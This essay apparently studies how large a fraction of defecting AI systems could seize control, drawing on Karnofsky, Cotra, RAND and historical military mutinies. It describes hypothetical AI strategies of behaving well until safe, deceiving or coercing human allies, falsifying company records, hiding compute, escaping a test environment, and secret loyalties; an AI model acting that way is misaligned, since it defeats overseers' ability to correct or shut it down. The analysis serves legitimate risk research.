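When Karnofsky wrote, models did not yet reason at length before answering. Reasoning models get better results by using more computing on each task, so AI may first match human experts at a very high running cost. Ryan Greenblatt explored the consequences in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*.

In his example, a leading company has $15 million worth of computing available every hour. A top human expert costs $300 an hour, and AI of the same ability initially costs ten times as much, so the company could run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Each would work about four hours for every hour a person works, so together they would do the work of 20,000 experts, which is 1/15,000 of Karnofsky's figure.

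The budget in the example looks realistic. Greenblatt assumed that OpenAI's spending on computing would triple every year from about $5 billion in 2024, which implies $45 billion in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion this year, according to Epoch AI.

The shortage of copies would probably not last. If efficiency improved 50-fold a year, the 20,000 would become a million after one year, and Greenblatt wrote in the comments on the essay that the shortage might last three months or less. By the time expert-level copies were plentiful, the company could also run a smaller number of much more capable ones. The objection therefore refutes the claim that hundreds of millions of copies would exist on the first day, but during the following year people might still face a large AI workforce led by a small number of superhuman systems.

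### From numbers to power

Karnofsky assumed that numbers and resources decide the outcome. He compared AI systems to a planet of highly skilled people, as numerous as humanity and multiplying fast, who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. But those people would have their own territory and power supply, whereas AI systems run on computers that belong to someone else.

The hardware of 2025 provides a rough test of whether a large number of AI workers is enough by itself. If every AI chip then running had run GPT-5 as productively as OpenAI's did, Epoch AI's median estimate would imply about 230 million digital workers, close to Karnofsky's 300 million. OpenAI's 7 million alone outnumbered the US armed forces. People were still in control because GPT-5 could not do everything a remote worker can, most of the chips were doing something else, and the systems had no common purpose.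 Karnofsky assumed human-level ability and full coordination, so this does not refute him, but it shows how heavily his conclusion depends on those two assumptions.

The same count could favour people if the AI systems were divided. Suppose 300 million human-level copies exist and 40% of them defect. Their operators would then have 180 million AI workers against 120 million defectors, assuming they could tell which were which. Karnofsky counts all the world's AIs together because he assumes that they share goals that people do not. His answer to the balance-of-power objection is therefore only as strong as the case that a large fraction of AIs would defect together.

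More workers also do not always get more done. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. Some work divides easily, such as searching a million programs for security flaws. Other work has to happen in order, and a campaign against an alert opponent may consist largely of steps that depend on the result of the previous one. Speed would help more than numbers with sequential work, but a count of workers does not include it. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects only about a million copies at a leading company, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

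Even a small number of AI agents can do serious harm. The 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they were skilled and had a way out of their test environment.

### Switching the computers off

An obvious objection to Karnofsky is that people could unplug the computers, and the data on hardware make this sound feasible. Five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing added since 2022 is in the United States, so one government could reach most of it.

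Karnofsky concedes that shutting down a few places with many servers would drastically reduce the number of AIs running. He argues that the AIs would foresee this and behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and these allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AIs could also falsify a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing the company's work. If armed forces already used AI widely, the systems might be able to defend a piece of territory. Such a base could grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

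He also expects companies to have built AI into the whole economy by then, because it is profitable. As in Christiano's scenario, the AIs that people turned to for help might have joined the defection. This argument depends on how deeply AI is embedded in the economy, so it would hold even if there were far fewer copies.

Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and for now a hidden base running millions of AI workers would be hard to conceal because of the electricity it would use. If a shutdown stopped 99% of 300 million workers, 3 million would remain, more than the world's largest employer has. On Epoch's median for 2025, that many digital workers would need about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the power use per H100-equivalent of OpenAI's fleet, they would draw around 220 megawatts, as much as 180,000 American homes, and an electricity company would notice a new customer of that size.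 The defectors could try to avoid notice by spreading themselves across many rented servers or waiting for more efficient chips and models.

Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger either. Karnofsky considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a tiny part of its computers, and borrows Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One escaped system could earn money, rent idle computers and run more copies of itself. The relevant number is then how many copies the world's chips could run, regardless of how much work people have delegated to AI.

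### The ceiling on delegation

The number of AI workers limits the delegated share, because AI cannot do more work than the available copies have time for. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers of 2025 could have taken over at most about 7% of the hours of America's 100 million knowledge workers, even if they could do every task. If Li and Bye's projections are right, the chips made through 2027 could cover all of those hours. After that, a shortage of hardware would no longer prevent AI from doing most American office work, and the delegated share would depend on what AI can do and what people let it do.

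Below that ceiling, the threshold can't be determined from the count. Ten million copies that write advertisements are less of a threat than a few hundred that control a national grid, but every copy counts equally toward the total. The counts also cover only work that someone could do at a computer, while defectors that had seized every data centre in the world would still need somebody to replace a burnt-out transformer.

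## Estimates that ask when AI could run without people

Ajeya Cotra, whose report supplied the quantities for Karnofsky's estimate, has also tried to forecast when AI will no longer need people to maintain and replace its hardware. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips the systems run on and the factories, power stations and robots that keep those chips running and produce new ones.

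Cotra wanted a milestone that would be harder to weaken than "artificial general intelligence", which some people say already exists. She chose self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep running without people. She thought it might arrive within five years, and more likely than not within ten. On that forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI would probably keep running for centuries.

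### What the test requires

Immediately after the last person died, the AIs would need robots to keep the power stations running, replace failed parts and maintain the data centres. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked the abilities to do all this.

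The test depends on deployment as well as ability, so Cotra's forecast is partly a forecast of how much people will delegate to AI. An AI system might be able to run power stations through robots in a world where people still did that work by hand. If those people died, the AI might not manage to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed, although Cotra allows that it might improvise. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the milestone. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

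Cotra's test requires AI systems both to survive without people and to keep growing for centuries, which is much harder. Growing for that long would require new science, but surviving for a few years would mainly require electricity and spare parts, because the installed chips would keep working. AI systems that could last only five years without people would fail the test, but they might still win a long struggle against people who relied on the same grid for water and food.

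### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the path to full automation into stages. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something without any people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner can only make a computer play worse.

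Her main example is farming, which has not reached adequacy. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines, and they would fall by 100% without farmers because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive.

The table below applies the stages to an imaginary farming district that normally harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain.

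| Stage | Harvest without people | Harvest without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 20 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Parity | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 1,050 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

At parity in this example, the district would still lose 90% of its harvest without the people, so it can reach parity while people remain indispensable. The result also depends on which machines are removed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares losing the people with going back to the AI of 2020, which would leave the farmers their tractors. If the district could harvest 700 tonnes with 2020 AI, it would reach parity only when the machines alone could harvest more than 700 tonnes.

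Cotra applies the stages to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest, which gives six milestones. The sectors are AI research and AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. She thought research adequacy was very close, although her best guess was that a laboratory staffed only by AI agents would grind to a halt within weeks. She expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

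Redwood Research reports that Cotra's median dates are early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Redwood itself forecasts research parity in early 2031 and a broader kind of parity in late 2034. This broader parity covers fighting wars as well as producing AI, so it is closer to the decisive threshold.

Cotra dates production parity several years before 2036, the year by which she gives self-sufficiency even odds. The two forecasts are compatible, because factories running without people would have to replace worn-out chips before they could add any. If the industry's yearly output equals 50% of the chips in use, and 20% of the chips in use wear out each year, output could fall by 60% before the stock began to shrink. If losing the people cut output by 90%, as at parity in the farming table, the AI population would slowly die out. Self-sufficiency therefore lies between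 production adequacy and production supremacy, and Cotra places it well before supremacy.

### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ by about forty years on when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

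Lee's main reason is that machines tend to spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's pavement delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from ubiquitous. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person and a hundred million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

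Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor, as was once true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies fall short too, especially the hands. To pick up an object without crushing it, a robot has to apply the right force, and human hands have a huge number of touch sensors that help with this. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots lack even the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn such skills.

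However, robots may not need better hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) add that the company Physical Intelligence has already done high-precision work with simple grippers.

Durability looks like the more serious problem. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. The number of robots in service is roughly yearly output multiplied by average working life, so a short life can offset high output. The research firm IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). That output would sustain a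 fleet of more than 2 million if each robot lasted three years, but only about 14,000 if each broke down beyond repair after a week.

**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He argues that thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these specialists' jobs because it would be profitable. She also expects AI to become intelligent enough to work out unfamiliar tasks by experiment, though it would do them badly at first.

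Lee doubts that the profit would be so large, since chip factories have already automated most of their routine work.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who has spent more than three years putting AI into chip factories, supports that doubt. It estimates that human-level AI would raise annual growth in advanced chip output from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%, so output would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The essay describes this estimate as ultimately a guess. The estimate also covers only the speed of growth, and a factory that needs no people could still grow slowly.

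A harder problem for Cotra, raised by Collier, is that chip factories depend on thousands of products from other industries, and companies have less incentive to automate the production of each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this work all at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Her forecast depends heavily on this, because running out of a single specialised chemical could eventually stop the chip factories.

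### How many robots there are

Cotra would forecast robot numbers by extending the trend, as forecasters do for solar panels and batteries. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If production doubled every year, it would reach about 16 million a year in 2035. Lee accepts that manufacturing grows predictably once a product is good enough, but he doubts that the trend for useful robots has begun. He says that Waymo's driverless car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

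So far, production of humanoid robots has more than doubled each year. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 robots worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese manufacturers alone.

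Far fewer of these robots do ordinary work. IDC put shipments in the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, of which 69% went to research and education, performances, and uses such as government centres that collect training data. The remaining 7,700 or so went to factories, shops, logistics, tourism, homes and other uses, many of which companies were still testing. But their share of shipments rose from 16% in 2025 to 31% in the first half of 2026.

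China accounted for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026), while most of the computing capacity added in recent years is in the United States. To get both robots and computing capacity, AI systems would for now need the industries of two rival powers.

Denain and Rivière also estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The main bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output of these gears would supply about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. At 1.5 to 3 million a year, a fleet of 10 million would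 take three to seven years to build, even if none wore out.

Making 10 million robots a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate leaves out robots that build other robots, which would speed up growth once there were enough capable ones. Until then, people could halt the expansion by refusing to do the work.

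### How many people AI would still need

Full self-sufficiency means AI needs no people at all, but Cotra thinks a weaker milestone, at which AI still needs some people, may matter more for policy. She guesses that today's AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how that number falls. She considers it plausible that millions of robots could one day sustain a sizeable AI civilisation with help from only a few thousand people.

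Lee disagrees, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. Somebody would still have to climb telephone poles, pull cables through crawl spaces, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck. He first suggested that tens of millions of people would be needed, then said he did not know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

Cotra's figure would require robots to do nearly all of the work. If 50 million people do the work now and robots take over 99% of it, enough is left for 500,000 full-time jobs. In practice it would take more people, since a worker in Chile cannot also cover a mine in Australia. Robots would have to do 99.99% of the work to bring the remainder down to 5,000 jobs.

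The number determines how many people the AIs would have to win over or coerce. A few thousand willing or coerced workers might be enough for a largely automated industry, but tens of millions would be much harder to control. Lee can imagine AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse.

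### RAND's study of extinction

The American research organisation RAND came to the question of self-sufficiency by studying human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, examines whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering (deliberately wrecking the climate). Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out.

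The study concluded that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but not impossible. Pathogens were a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Vermeer and colleagues identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
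- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The last condition follows from the difficulty of killing everyone. A plague that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. To find and kill them, the AI would have to keep running after the society that maintained its power supply had collapsed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND's study considers events in the wrong order. An AI that had taken control would not need a sudden catastrophe. It could order some people to make weapons or kill others, and it could take its time, because people would probably never regain control. The objection assumes that AI rule would be stable, which is far from certain while the AI depends on human work. But it correctly separates control from extinction. The ability to operate without people, one of RAND's four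 conditions, is essential for killing everyone but not for ruling them.

### Power before self-sufficiency

Cotra also distinguishes self-sufficiency from takeover. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and warns against waiting for it before putting safeguards in place. She expects that by the time of production supremacy, every country will depend on a fully automated military, and AI could then easily take over if it wanted to.

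People would still have some power over an AI government that depended on their labour. If the workers who maintain the grid all stopped at once, the AIs would eventually stop too. But the workers would need to organise a strike that the AIs could not detect or break, and they would lose their own electricity long before the last data centre failed. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour, and often their subjects still could not remove them. Whether workers could use this dependence to remove an AI government depends largely on who controls the means of force.

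People could also lose control too gradually to notice. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the erosion of human agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" of loss. Decisions might seem to get easier until AI had shaped every option people chose between. People would still be doing much of the physical work, and AI would still fail Cotra's test.

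Self-sufficiency may be more useful for predicting what defecting AIs would try to do. Cotra points out that an AI that attempted a takeover today would have to work towards self-sufficiency, perhaps by manipulating or coercing people into secretly building infrastructure. Investigators could look for signs of this, such as unexplained orders for robots, chips or generators, years before any AI could survive without people.

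## Governments that fell when part of their forces changed sides

Governments have always relied on soldiers and police who could turn against them. These forces hold almost all of a state's coercive capacity and can usually fire without anyone's approval. In the defecting-share formula, the delegated share and the unconfirmed part are therefore both close to 100%, so the defecting share is roughly the fraction of the forces that changes sides. Some governments have fallen after about 5% of their army turned on them, and others have survived larger losses for years, so there is no single fraction to use as a first guess at the decisive threshold for AI systems.

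### Madagascar in October 2025

In Madagascar, a small army unit called CAPSAT has helped to bring down two presidents. According to the German broadcaster DW's *Madagascar* (2025), CAPSAT controls personnel management, logistics and technical support, and is not a front-line combat unit.

Protests over power cuts and water shortages began on 25 September 2025. The United Nations said that at least 22 people died in the first days, some of them killed by the security forces. President Andry Rajoelina disputed the toll and dismissed his government, but the protests continued.

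On Saturday 11 October, CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, called on camera for the security forces to stop repressing the protesters. His message spread widely, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026). His soldiers clashed with gendarmes, the militarised police accused of much of the violence, then drove into the capital, Antananarivo, where crowds welcomed them.

The next day CAPSAT's officers announced in a video that all orders to the army, air force and navy would now come from CAPSAT headquarters. AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) reports that neither the military command nor any other unit responded immediately. Gendarmerie officers released their own video, admitting "faults and excesses" but saying that gendarmes would take orders only from gendarmerie headquarters. The armed forces minister endorsed a new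 army chief whom CAPSAT had chosen. Rajoelina left the country that day, reportedly on a French military aircraft.

On 14 October the National Assembly impeached Rajoelina for fleeing, and Randrianirina announced that his unit had taken power. The High Constitutional Court then handed him the presidency, according to International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025). He appointed a largely civilian cabinet to govern alongside a military-led committee for up to two years. A year later he was still in office, and Russia was training his army and supplying it with weapons, as allAfrica's *Madagascar Marks Uprising Anniversary as Russian Influence Grows* (2026) reports.

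Awami's BBC report *Elite Madagascar military unit says it has seized power* attributes CAPSAT's influence to its size, its arms depot and its position close to the capital. Rajoelina had tried to guard against a mutiny by placing loyal officers in other units, but a risk analyst told DW that CAPSAT had stayed independent of him. CAPSAT exchanged fire with the gendarmes near its camp, but it never had to defeat the rest of the army, because the rest did not fight for the president.

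### The 2009 mutiny and the size of CAPSAT

Rajoelina owed his own rise to CAPSAT. In early 2009, as mayor of Antananarivo, he led protests against President Marc Ravalomanana. The presidential guard shot dead at least 30 demonstrators on 7 February, and the army and gendarmerie then put down the unrest. Small Arms Survey's *Ethos of Exploitation* (2011), a study of the country's security forces, concludes that the protests were fading and that only the CAPSAT mutiny made the change of president possible.

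The mutineers had several motives. In the days before the mutiny, CAPSAT soldiers refused to go on patrol because senior officers were keeping the soldiers' allowances. Rich associates of Rajoelina had also paid some of the unit's officers large sums. On 8 March the mutineers barricaded the road to their camp and claimed that the presidential guard was about to attack it. The rest of the military, already at odds with Ravalomanana over a reshuffle of its top ranks, did not intervene. The mutiny spread to other barracks, and the defence minister resigned, reportedly under duress (Global Voices, 2009).

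On 17 March, Ravalomanana gave up and transferred power to a group of senior officers led by an admiral loyal to him. The mutineers seized the officers in front of television cameras, drove them to the CAPSAT camp and ordered them to hand power to Rajoelina.

About 600 soldiers were stationed at the camp, according to the Reuters reporter Iloniaina, in *Madagascar soldiers mutiny*. Small Arms Survey gives the strength of the army as 12,500 and of the gendarmerie as 8,100:

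600 ÷ 12,500 = 4.8% of the army

600 ÷ 20,600 = 2.9% of the army and gendarmerie together

These figures are upper limits for the start of the mutiny because, according to Iloniaina, nobody knew how many of the 600 had joined. About 30 armed soldiers, or 0.25% of the army, were guarding the road. News coverage of the 2025 takeover gave no headcount for CAPSAT, but the army was still about the same size, so the unit would again have made up around 5% of it if the unit's size had not changed.

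A count of soldiers also leaves out what the soldiers did. CAPSAT made up a twentieth of the army but handled a much larger share of its supplies and personnel work. An army that delegated only those functions to AI might hand over a small share of its soldiers' jobs and still give the AI systems power over the rest of the army.

### Other mutinies and their outcomes

The Russian revolution of February 1917 began in much the same way. After troops in the capital, Petrograd, had fired on crowds, part of one regiment refused to do so again and went from barracks to barracks to bring out others. Soviet historians counted about 10,000 soldiers in revolt on the first morning and 67,000 by the evening, from a garrison of roughly 170,000. The evening count was about 40% of the garrison but 1% of an army of around 7 million, most of which was at the front. The front-line forces could have marched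 on the city, but their commanders advised the tsar to abdicate, and he did so three days after the mutiny began.

In Turkey, the plotters of July 2016 had far more firepower than CAPSAT but failed overnight. The Turkish general staff put their number at 8,651, or 1.5% of the armed forces, though the government had an interest in making support for the coup look small. The plotters had tanks and fighter jets, captured the chief of the general staff and bombed parliament. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan escaped, appeared on television through a video call and asked people to go into the streets. Senior commanders publicly opposed the coup, and most of the army stayed loyal.

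Madagascar has also had unsuccessful revolts. In 2010 a small group of military police mutinied, and security forces overran their barracks, as Iloniaina reported in *Madagascar forces storm barracks to quell mutiny*. In November of that year the colonel who had led the CAPSAT mutiny tried to overthrow Rajoelina, but this time he failed.

A much larger split in Madagascar's armed forces had a worse result. After the disputed election of December 2001, they divided "down the middle", in Small Arms Survey's words, between the sitting president and Ravalomanana. Both sides armed reservists and civilians, and several hundred people died over six months. Foreign pressure eventually helped settle the dispute in Ravalomanana's favour.

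In Syria, President Bashar al-Assad ordered reliable units to attack protesters in 2011, and an estimated tens of thousands of soldiers later deserted from an army of about 220,000. Most left alone or in small groups and could not take much heavy equipment, whereas CAPSAT changed sides as a unit, with its commander, vehicles and weapons. Assad stayed in power through 13 years of civil war. When rebels advanced again in late 2024, much of his army stopped fighting, and his government fell in less than two weeks.

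| Case | Share that defected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2016 | 1.5% of the armed forces | Coup failed overnight |
| Madagascar, 2009 | At most 4.8% of the army at the start | President resigned after nine days |
| Madagascar, 2025 | About 5% of the army at the start, if CAPSAT was the same size as in 2009 | President fled within about a day |
| Syria, from 2011 | Roughly 10% of the army or more, over several years | Civil war; president stayed until 2024 |
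| Petrograd, 1917 | 40% of the garrison, 1% of the whole army, on the first day | Tsar abdicated after three days |
| Madagascar, 2002 | About 50% of the armed forces | Six months of conflict |

The percentages don't correspond to the results, and they describe different moments. The figures for CAPSAT and Petrograd come from the start of a process that drew in or paralysed other forces, while the figure for Syria accumulated over years. A defection that starts small can end with almost nobody defending the government.

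### What the datasets record

Larger collections of cases don't supply a percentage either. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examined 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictatorship faced a mostly nonviolent mass movement that its police had failed to stop. It recorded whether the military first used large-scale violence against the protesters, shifted its loyalty by refusing to do so, or staged a coup.

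| Military's response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 with a known result |

In this sample, leaders almost always fell when the military abandoned them, but most fell even when it did not, usually because of pressure from within their own coalition. The sample leaves out coups without mass protests, so it can't show how well defection works when the public is indifferent.

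Some of the armies that shifted their loyalty just stayed in their barracks, as in Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1989. This resembles the quieter version of Christiano's scenario, and requiring human approval would not prevent such inaction.

Croissant and colleagues treat defection as a decision by the military as an institution and do not record what fraction of soldiers took part. They do record some safeguards against it. In 28 of their 40 cases, the ruler had a separate security service to counterbalance and spy on the army, and the army obeyed the ruler and repressed protesters in 12 of those 28 (43%). It did so in 7 of the 12 cases without such a service (58%). Recruitment appears to have mattered more. Armies coded as selecting people by ethnic, religious, tribal or family ties used repression in 11 of 17 cases (65%), compared with 8 of the other 23 (35%).

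These differences come from few cases, and rulers who distrust their army have more reason to set up a rival service. Still, they suggest that monitoring a force protects a government less than the force's loyalty does. The same may apply to AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely than violent ones to cause large-scale loyalty shifts. Security forces facing nonviolent campaigns tended to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support. Desertion and switching sides were more common in violent campaigns, as in Syria. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of such disloyalty. Separating large shifts from small ones is a step towards measuring a threshold, but "large-scale"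 is still a category rather than a percentage.

### Why no fixed fraction exists

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why a small group can defeat a much larger army without fighting it. He describes a coup as a coordination problem in which each officer does what he expects the others to do, because most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting their colleagues. Plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, so they often seize a broadcasting station early and tend to announce the coup as if its outcome were settled.

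A simple example shows how much an officer's expectation of success matters. Suppose he gains 1 point by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 9 by joining one that fails, and neither gains nor loses by staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of success is above 90%. Now suppose the coup's leaders would punish officers who stayed loyal. If a loyal officer loses 9 points when the government falls and gains 1 when it survives, joining is worthwhile once he thinks the chance of success is above 50%, even though his opinion of the president is the same.

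In 2009 the CAPSAT mutineers had good reason to exaggerate their support, because if enough officers believed the claim, they would make it true by acting on it. One of the mutiny's leaders told reporters that "75 percent of soldiers are with us", but The Tech's *Madagascar Crisis Worsens After Mutiny by Soldiers* (2009) noted that it was impossible to gauge how far the defiance went. In 2025 CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces before it was clear that anyone would obey. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's video call worked against the coup by showing undecided officers that he was free and fighting back.

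Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, likewise argues that troops are influenced by whether they think the regime is fragile, which they judge partly from the international response. She also stresses that it matters whether the regime gives them economic or political benefits.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had given the general form of the argument in 1978, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot, strike or other collective act before that person will. The final turnout depends on how the thresholds are distributed, so knowing their average isn't enough to predict it.

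Suppose an army has 20 equal units, each about the size of CAPSAT. The first has a threshold of 0 and mutinies by itself, perhaps over unpaid allowances. The second has a threshold of 1, the third a threshold of 2, and so on up to 19. After the first unit mutinies, the second joins it, then the third joins those two, and so on until the whole army has changed sides.

Suppose the government pays the second unit its allowances on time, and that unit's threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first unit still mutinies, but no other unit will join until at least two have mutinied, so the mutiny stops at 5% of the army.

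| Thresholds of the 20 units | Average threshold | Units that mutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to 19 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on to 19 | 9.55 | 1 |

The two armies are almost identical, and a morale survey would probably not reveal the difference. In both, 5% of the soldiers start the mutiny. It spreads to the whole army in one but doesn't spread in the other, so the initial share of mutineers doesn't by itself determine the outcome.

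A false report can restart the stalled mutiny. If the units in the second army heard that 75% of soldiers were on the mutineers' side, they might believe that 15 other units had already joined. If they did, the 16 units with a threshold of 15 or less would join, which would be enough to make the remaining four join too.

Granovetter's model leaves out differences in units' size, weapons and information, as well as the units that would fight the mutineers instead of waiting. A government could also punish the first unit to defect, which would raise the others' thresholds. These complications make the critical fraction vary even more between countries and from week to week.

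### How far the comparison with AI holds

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that people who controlled a fraction of a country's military AI might be able to seize power, since coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions" that could prevent other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so the CAPSAT camp held about one battalion.

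The report is mainly about people who use AI to take power. It notes that even dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would not need them. Soldiers' refusals have mattered in Madagascar since at least 1972, when a paramilitary police force shot at protesters in the capital but the army and gendarmerie refused to, and the president had to hand over power. If robots had made up all three forces and followed his orders, he might have stayed in power.

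Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make such a coup possible:

- A head of state or company chief could openly insist on systems that put his or her orders first.
- A developer could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would then design their successors to share it, until some of them ran weapons.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup, design weapons or hack military robots that others had deployed.

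If AI systems were secretly loyal, a very large share of them would defect together, since a few compromised systems could pass the same loyalty to an entire workforce. The report recommends that armies buy AI from several providers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It considers systems far more capable than those of 2025.

A defection by AI systems acting for themselves would differ from a mutiny in ways that point in both directions.

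CAPSAT had crowds on its side and took over a working state. Parliament impeached the president, a court transferred his powers, and civilians agreed to serve as ministers. Chenoweth and Stephan argue in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011; statistics corrected by them in April 2026) that mass participation in nonviolent campaigns helps to shift soldiers' loyalty. Few people would march for an openly rebellious AI, and few judges would transfer power to one. Soldiers who stood aside because they did not want to kill their compatriots for an unpopular president would not have that reason to hold back against machines.

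Suppose that taking over a country requires half of its forces to join or stand aside. CAPSAT supplied about 5% and got the other 45% from people who agreed with it, feared it or waited to see who would win. AI systems that could win nobody over would have to run the full 50% themselves or stop those forces from acting, for instance by cutting off their fuel and communications. On this reasoning, a few per cent is too low a general estimate for AI, although it might be enough for systems that controlled what every other unit needed.

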